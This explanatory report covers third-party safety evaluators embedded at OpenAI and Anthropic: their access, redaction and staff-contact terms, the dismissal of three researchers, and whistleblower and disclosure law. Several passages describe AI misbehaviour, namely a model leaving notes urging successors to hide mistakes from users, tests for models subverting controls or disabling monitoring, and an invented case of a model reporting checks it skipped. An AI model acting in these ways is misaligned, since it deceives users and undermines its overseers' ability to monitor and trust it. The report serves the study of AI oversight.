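OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. It called them the first phase of its embedded assessments and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. Each evaluator's access would depend on its assignment.

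Apollo planned to send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, for example by weakening the controls on a later model. This was a practical concern because OpenAI had recently reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users.

Apollo would test four claims:

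1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If they did attempt it, their reasoning would give them away.

For the first claim, Apollo needs to see how OpenAI trained its models as well as how they behave. A model that never resists being shut down may have learned to accept human control, or its developer may have trained it to pass shutdown tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had made this point. Apollo would therefore receive relevant code, data and records of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they earned. It could also query versions of the models from partway through training.

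OpenAI could still withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It promised not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is helpful but hard to check, because a training record might reveal both a secret method and an embarrassing failure, and Apollo can't judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding a document it has never seen.

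Apollo planned two reports. It could publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions, but could not ask for a removal simply because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could then explain how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Information from conversations with employees needed a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent confirmation.

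Transluce was due to begin its six-week pilot in early December. It would see a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results from internal-only models. Transluce would be checking whether OpenAI's tests catch misbehaviour, and the most revealing failure might well occur in the newest model, which the public has never used.

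In return, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions from its OpenAI contact to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is a clear improvement on 2022, when Nathan Labenz could reach a board member only through friends and lost his place as a tester soon afterwards. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't finalised the details.

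METR's assignment was to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and the developer rewards the results it wants. METR would get transcripts of the model's attempts, saved versions from different stages of the run, and records from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. It could decide what to investigate within that run. This is deep access to important evidence, and much more informative than a week with a finished model.

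The subject was still much narrower than METR had wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's proposal "envisions a broad survey of misalignment". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two organisations had provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, would examine what happens inside models during training, to help with debugging and alignment. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire would also publish what it learned. Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looked a lot like contract work, and it does resemble the help that a second-party contractor gives. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't mistake it for oversight.

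Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good on its own. That speaks well of its motives, but its owners might still hope for a later offer from a company it is assessing.

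### The terms side by side

The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are best known. Anthropic's second tier has publication rights similar to the third tier's but less access.

| | Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, third tier (METR) | OpenAI pilot (Apollo) | OpenAI pilot (Transluce) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One chapter of a risk report | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three categories off limits | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specified models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
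| Developer approves evaluator's staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Payment | Unknown | None | Unknown; Apollo generally charges a market price | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Prior approval | Yes | No | Not for conclusions | Not for the report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can withhold approval of the whole report | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
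| Disclosure of redactions | Unknown | METR can describe and dispute them | Apollo can explain their effect | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Appeal | Unknown | Public objection | Unknown | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

The unknown terms matter because they can weaken the generous ones. For example, a developer that cannot edit an evaluator's report may still influence the findings if it can choose which individuals the evaluator sends.

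Apollo's and Transluce's redaction terms are much broader than METR's at Anthropic because they cover "non-public information", which is almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo and Transluce's main protection is that they can tell readers about the effect of the redactions. METR used a similar right in its November report to tell readers that most of the best evidence was missing, but readers still couldn't check that evidence.

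### One finding under four sets of terms

An invented case illustrates the differences. In early January 2027, an evaluator gives an unreleased model 200 long programming tasks. In six of them (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 6.4%), the model reports that it ran checks it had skipped. The developer trains the model further, launches a later version on 1 March and never releases the version the evaluator tested.

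The finding would not help a terrorist, but it would be very useful to a business planning to let the model work unsupervised, because even a 3% rate of false reports means someone has to check the work.

Under the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, OpenAI would learn of the result in January, but nobody else would without its written permission. That requirement would still apply after the March launch, because OpenAI never released the version tested. Customers might have to wait until January 2029 or later to hear about the six runs.

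Much the same could happen in Anthropic's first tier if the evaluator's narrow assignment covered such a test, which SecureBio's review of a chapter on weapons would not. Anthropic would learn of the result in January and then decide whether the evaluator could tell the public. It might well say yes, since it has published plenty of criticism of its own models, including Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. But the evaluator could not overrule a refusal, and the published descriptions of the tier don't establish whether it could disclose one.

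METR, in the third tier, could publish the figure of six in 200 once Anthropic had checked the text for material it was allowed to redact. That could easily happen in February, before the launch. Anthropic would have no obvious ground for removing the figure, because the rate at which the model misreported its work is not customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If METR had also worked out that an unusual design feature caused the behaviour, Anthropic could remove that explanation. METR could then tell readers that a technical detail was missing and whether it thought the cut was fair.

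In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI's staff would again learn first. Transluce could not publish the result, because the model was internal-only, but it would include the result in the unredacted findings for the Safety and Security Committee. The pilot should end in mid-January, so the committee might have the findings well before the launch. It could then ask what OpenAI had done about the six runs and whether anyone had tested the new version for the same fault. Customers would know nothing about the result, so whether it helps them would depend on the committee.

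Transluce could also run the same 200 tasks on the version OpenAI released in March and publish the result, so the public might see a clean score without learning of the earlier failures. Transluce could tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers couldn't tell from that alone whether the missing result was six false reports or 60.

If OpenAI had launched the exact version that Transluce tested, the ban might no longer apply, because the model would no longer be internal-only. But Transluce's published terms don't specify whether the ban depends on the model's status on the day of the test or the day of publication. A sentence in the contract could settle this, and the two sides could agree on it more easily before anyone had found a problem.

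### Whether OpenAI kept its word

Critics said the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages or discuss the work with employees who hadn't been approved, so they had less access than a typical employee.

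Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that during his last week he saw outside evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised them employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have a grievance, and this is only his account, but the evaluators' statements support his main point. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo said that a truly independent assessment would need employee-level access.

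OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and help establish best practice. OpenAI also said that evaluators could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. Ahmad defended the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for judging timely safety claims.

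The industry had not agreed on a standard, but there were plenty of proposals, including AEF-1, the evaluators' open letter and METR's suggestions of 14 October. Anthropic, a direct competitor, had also shown a month earlier that a company could offer much broader access. OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees could see. The lack of one might explain why it wanted to start cautiously, but not why Altman had promised more in September.

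A better defence of the pilots is that Apollo doesn't need every Slack message to find out whether training rewarded a model for evading its controls. The training records, the rewards and the intermediate models are probably more useful. A defined claim also makes it harder for either side to end with a vague answer. OpenAI's choice to start with training is especially sensible because most earlier evaluators saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release.

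Access to Slack matters more for evaluating how OpenAI itself behaves. Evaluators won't learn from a model's transcripts that a manager overruled a safety team to meet a launch date, but they might from messages between the people involved. OpenAI's September document included the question of whether its teams had followed the conditions of their safety cases, but Mowshowitz noted that none of the four pilots was designed to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap is more important than the lack of Slack access, because evaluators with wider access could still have no mandate to check.

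He was nevertheless glad that the pilots were happening, and thought that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without anyone forcing it to. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Transluce's planned follow-up in 2027 is some evidence that OpenAI also sees them as a first step. A firm timetable for providing the access that Altman promised would be stronger evidence.

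### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic's programme drew more criticism for its size than for its terms. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, published on 16 October, quoted Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell supported the arrangement but thought Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision weakened its case, because large banks are supervised by whole teams of resident inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of tested procedure.

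Krell mainly argues that the six will have little time for their own tests if they spend most of it keeping up with documents. People with employee-level access receive the same large volume of documents as employees, including risk reviews, incident reports and test results. In his experience of auditing large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the parts they have time to check, and readers then assume the other parts are safe.

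The summer's investigation at OpenAI partly supports both sides of this argument. Three people established a great deal in six days, but only because AI agents did most of the reading, and the agents made mistakes. The investigators were also studying one attack over a short period. Overseeing a whole company's safety practices is a much larger job, and a problem may be less obvious than a break-in.

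Six people can still do useful work if they don't try to read everything. They could pick a few of Anthropic's most important safety claims and trace each one to the original test records. They could also read a random sample of incident reports, which would tell them more about the unread reports than a sample chosen by the company. METR has promised to describe the limits of its scope and access. Naming the teams and systems it didn't examine would help readers, because a report that finds no problem in a department means little if METR didn't examine that department.

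Krell wants Anthropic to bring in more evaluators as its models become more capable. Space and laptops are easy to provide, but experienced evaluators are scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of them. It has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Rotating staff, as bank regulators do, would make evaluators less likely to grow too close to the people they assess, but it would require more of METR's staff because each newcomer needs time to learn how the company works.

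Banning individuals from working at two developers at once would be a reasonable way to keep one company's secrets from reaching another. But a ban on whole organisations could make the shortage much worse, because it would prevent METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer might then have an evaluator that could not get the same kind of access at any other company, and so had even more reason to stay on good terms with its host.

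## Autumn 2026: when a developer's staff talk to evaluators

An evaluator with a desk inside a company can talk to its staff as well as read its files. Documents mostly help the evaluator answer questions they already know to ask. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Suppose an evaluator requests every alert from the system that monitors a company's AI agents, and finds that staff followed up all of them. An engineer then mentions over lunch that the system doesn't cover one kind of job, so misbehaviour there would never raise an alert. The evaluator would probably not have found this gap by reading more alerts.

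Conversations with staff are better as a source of leads than as proof, because an employee may be repeating a rumour or may have misunderstood another team's work.

Developers worry about what else an employee might mention. A company can log who opened a file and redact a paragraph before anyone sees it, but it can't log or redact a remark over lunch. The engineer may not be able to explain the gap in monitoring without describing how the company trains its agents. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings says information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

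If a secret later turns up at a competitor, the company may have no way to find out who let it slip. The lack of a record can also hurt employees, because someone wrongly accused of saying too much can't easily show what they said.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

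*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

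The researchers gave their account on 8 October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's statement, in which he says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge. He says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job." According to him, nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing.

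Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says that Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

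Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, not for the reason he was told. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, and he also rejects the reason he was told. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

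OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The note refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI is extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

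OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was. The recipient may have been bound by an NDA that covered the information, in which case the harm to OpenAI was probably small. Balesni invited the company to write to the three of them directly with any specific concerns, and said he expected it wouldn't.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have shared something he wasn't authorized to. OpenAI could also have applied a vague rule unusually strictly to people who had become inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says OpenAI used a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. That history makes the suspicion understandable,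 but it isn't evidence about what Balesni or Korbak shared.

OpenAI's reasons for keeping the details private don't justify leaving its rules unclear. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do that without revealing anything about the three people it dismissed. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

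The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR in its November pilots. All three criticised the new programme. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, they also argued that the programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

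### Who may talk to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in their rules on staff contact than in almost any other term. METR wanted to interview staff privately, because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager who is in the room or whose colleague is taking notes. But OpenAI employees accompanied the outside researchers during the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

UA.News reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, which is close to what METR asked for. This doesn't oblige anyone to be frank, but it lets METR find its own sources. If Anthropic later accused an employee of saying too much, the employee could point to the company's instructions.

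At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has authorised, though UA.News says Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce, too, can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

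A list of approved staff has some advantages. OpenAI can brief the people on it about what they mustn't reveal and make sure the engineers who ran the relevant training have time to answer questions. These engineers are probably the right people to start with for Apollo's four narrow claims.

But the list is a poor way to find blind spots. The employee who knows about a problem may work on a team that nobody thought to include, and Apollo can suggest only people it has heard of. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer loyal or discreet employees, and Apollo would find it hard to tell if the company had chosen them for that.

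The rule on notice is harder to defend. If an employee wants to tell Apollo that her manager ignored a warning, OpenAI will learn that she has contacted Apollo before she has explained why. Even a notice without her name would warn the company that someone was trying to talk. After the October dismissals, many employees would probably decide not to try. OpenAI could get most of the security benefit by having Apollo notify someone outside the employee's line of management, such as the board committee that Transluce can already approach directly.

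### How attestation works

Apollo can't publish something just because an OpenAI employee said it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "Employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols, and Apollo has described how this affects its reports. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for nine days while OpenAI's staff were using an unreleased model:

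1. Apollo can look for independent evidence, such as a nine-day gap in the monitoring records. If it can establish the fact that way, it doesn't need an attestation, though OpenAI may still ask it to redact confidential details.
2. If it can't, it asks OpenAI for a formal attestation that the engineer's statement is correct.
3. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can use the information in its public report.
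4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This procedure protects OpenAI from a public accusation based on a misunderstanding. It also helps readers, who can trust a fact the company has formally confirmed more than a remark by an unnamed employee.

A refusal is much harder to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because the answer would reveal a secret, or because the truth is embarrassing. If Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined one attestation, readers will learn almost nothing. They would learn a lot more if Apollo could write that OpenAI had declined to confirm whether monitoring was continuous, and that Apollo therefore couldn't rule out attempts at subversion during internal use. The usefulness of the right therefore depends on how specific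 Apollo can be without publishing the employee's information.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only two approved engineers knew about the nine days, OpenAI could easily guess which of them had talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking a broader question, such as whether the monitoring system was ever off during the period under assessment, and by sending it with several others.

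An evaluator also needs the opposite kind of check, such as METR's private interviews at Anthropic in 2025, which were meant to check the company's answers against what employees said.

### What whistleblower law covers

An employee who reports a danger has much better legal protection for telling a government than for telling an evaluator. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains whistleblower rules written for developers of the most powerful AI models. They protect employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for giving certain information to any of the following:

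- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

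SB 53's list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, so the law would not protect what Korbak told METR, even if OpenAI dismissed him only for that. His own explanation could matter more in court, because the law does protect warnings to a superior if they meet the threshold. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. It is hard to say whether Korbak's concerns about monitoring met the threshold, because a model can become harder to monitor without yet posing a specific and substantial danger.

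The European Union's main protection is its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including self-employed people and those working under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so an evaluator's employee who learned of a breach while working for a developer may qualify. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and an employee in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

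The directive protects reports made through an internal channel or to a competent public authority. It also protects public disclosure under stricter conditions, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. A private conversation with an evaluator normally fits none of these categories. It might be protected if the developer had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows outside parties to do.

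Evaluators' own staff have less protection in California because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only the developer's employees. The state's general whistleblower law protects an evaluator's employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it mainly limits what her own employer can do and can't stop a developer from ending the evaluator's access. Federal trade secret law gives anyone immunity from trade secret claims for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity may not help an evaluator whose finding is dangerous but reveals nothing illegal.

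Company policies fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, including concerns about the safety or societal impact of the company's technology. Elsewhere, OpenAI says employees have the right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

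Staff at other companies may have less written policy to rely on. When AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, compared the companies, Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its own safety rules, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies. A policy is also weaker than a law because the company that wrote it usually decides whether someone acted in good faith. OpenAI could say it had followed its policy in October, since it maintains that it dismissed the three for mishandling information, not for raising concerns.

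In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* lists this among the letter's four demands. An embedded evaluator seems to be such an organisation, and it has already promised to keep the developer's secrets. A developer could therefore promise in writing not to punish employees who tell its embedded evaluators about a safety problem in good faith, with exceptions for a few types of information such as customer data.

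## From 2025: what the law asks evaluators to tell governments

Whistleblower law protects individual employees who go to the authorities, but it doesn't settle what an evaluator may or must tell them as an organisation. A finding can reach a government in three ways: the developer reports it, the evaluator reports it, or the government demands it from one of them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly required developers to report findings and given governments the power to demand them, and have done much less to require evaluators to report.

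The choice matters most when the developer and evaluator disagree. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model could help someone poison a city's water supply, and the developer thinks the test was flawed. If only the developer reports, the government may hear that outside testing raised no serious concerns. If the evaluator can report too, the government hears both views. If the government can demand the files, it can judge for itself, but only if it knows there is something to ask for.

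### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on developers. A company with one of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate it for serious risks and tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice published in July 2025 adds deadlines for companies that sign it, such as five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

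Signatories to the code also promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this clause as an example of outside testing entering regulation. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could be important because the field has only a few hundred staff.

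The company also sends the AI Office a report on each new model, which should include any available reports by its external evaluators. It must respect existing confidentiality obligations in doing so, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The confidentiality condition makes more sense as protection for an evaluator's secret test items than as a loophole for the company. Although the company usually wrote the NDA, it can waive secrecy that exists for its own benefit, so it would struggle to use the NDA as an excuse to withhold a report.

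Signatories to the code give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can delay publication under that procedure by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 had no such limit. This part of the code wouldn't help an evaluator who found a fault in a snapshot that the company never released.

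Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate for itself. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

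An evaluator that the Commission appointed would be in a very different position from METR at Anthropic or Apollo at OpenAI. The Commission would choose the evaluator and receive the findings directly, and the developer would have no contractual right to approve them. The evaluator would still have to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, as Article 78 of the AI Act requires of everyone involved in applying the law. The authorities may ask only for information they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it.

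These protections against leaks are sensible, but they give the public no right to read the results. The Commission could make a developer fix a model without customers learning what was wrong with it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California also started with developers. SB 53, which also protects some of their employees as whistleblowers, requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues note that the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

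New York's RAISE Act will put a similar duty on large developers from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

Under California's law, a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count as an incident, but not if this happens during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The exception has a good reason, because a developer that had to report every successful deception test might run fewer of them. But if Apollo got a model to disable its monitoring in such a test, the developer wouldn't have to report an incident, even if Apollo expected the model to do the same in ordinary use. The developer might include the result in its next quarterly summary to the state.

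SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state's attorney general also asks for information from anyone who knows about cybersecurity incidents like the one at Hugging Face. An evaluator could presumably respond, but an invitation from the state doesn't release it from an NDA, except where the law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

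Several newer measures deal with the evaluators themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls these evaluators independent verification organizations (IVOs). The table shows the main measures the paper describes, as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must developers be assessed? | Who approves the assessors |
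|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs, which have until 2028 to qualify |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | AI auditors have to register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No; voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs |
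| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | No named authority, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large developers, every six months | The Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Mainly CAISI |

California's two laws deal with who may carry out evaluations. SB 813 lets an organisation earn a designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, neither law creates a way for findings to reach the state. They could still be useful later, because a law requiring audits would need a list of suitable auditors.

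Illinois goes furthest, as a large developer will have to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance with one section of SB 315, which also requires it to publish a safety framework. This will give outsiders a regular place in the process, but it is narrower than an audit of whether the company's models are safe. A developer with a vague framework might pass easily. If an auditor found something alarming that the section didn't cover, its contract would probably determine whom it could tell, much as it does for evaluators today.

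### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

No federal law requires an outside assessment. The FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill in October 2026, has support from both parties and would have IVOs verify that very large developers are reducing catastrophic risks.

The Great American AI Act had not even got that far. It would override some state AI laws and give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity could make evaluators less afraid to publish an unwelcome finding, but it might also stop a company from suing an evaluator whose careless test broke into its systems. After the breaches of summer 2026, that risk seems to outweigh the benefit.

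For now, the federal government has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories on 29 September included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026).

The Accord is voluntary, and Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it self-regulatory. An auditor hired under it would have no legal duty to tell the government anything, however much it learned, and the government cannot enforce the Accord in court. But the Accord may have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never had would run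 a real risk of FTC action.

### When a court or agency demands the files

The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that, according to an official, the agency planned to demand information and testimony from leading developers, "including Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR". Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also named METR alongside the two companies, both of which it evaluates.

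The FTC may want only METR's records, since METR doesn't sell chatbots to consumers. The agency can demand documents from anyone likely to hold relevant ones, whether or not it suspects them of anything. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the first demands went to the two companies on 14 October, with third-party organisations to follow.

Each 50-page demand asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. By 26 October, the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies that it wouldn't name. It had not publicly confirmed sending a demand to METR.

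California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's evidence includes OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control, which the attorney general cited when he announced the suit. The state's figure for the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack also matches what METR's investigators found. OpenAI cited the publication of independent reports as a sign of its openness, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,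 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both sides therefore have a reason to use evaluators' work, and may want to see what the public versions left out.

They would find a lot that the public hasn't seen. OpenAI cut many quotations from METR's report on the attack, and only a summary of the report on OpenAI's monitoring is public. The state can ask OpenAI for its copies of the full reports. But the evaluators may be the only ones with their early drafts and messages to each other, which could show, for example, that an investigator was much harsher about the company in private than in the report.

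An NDA doesn't let an evaluator refuse, because two private organisations can't agree to keep evidence from a court. In the United States, a demand would typically proceed as follows:

1. An agency or a party to a lawsuit tells the evaluator which documents it wants and by when. The evaluator must now keep everything relevant, even if its contract requires it to delete the files when the project ends.
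2. The evaluator tells the developer, unless the law forbids this, so that the developer can raise its own objections.
3. Their lawyers try to narrow the request, perhaps to one model and one month. If that fails, they can ask for a formal ruling to limit or cancel it.
4. The evaluator asks for protection for the rest. A court can issue a protective order that lets only certain people, such as the lawyers and their experts, read trade secrets. An agency can agree to treat the material as confidential.
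5. The evaluator hands over the documents. Some may still become public if the case goes to trial.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should require the evaluator to notify the developer and seek protection, so nobody has to negotiate these steps as a deadline approaches. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts already contained similar terms. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve whistleblowers' rights and include a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. They warn that overly strict rules on notice and review could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

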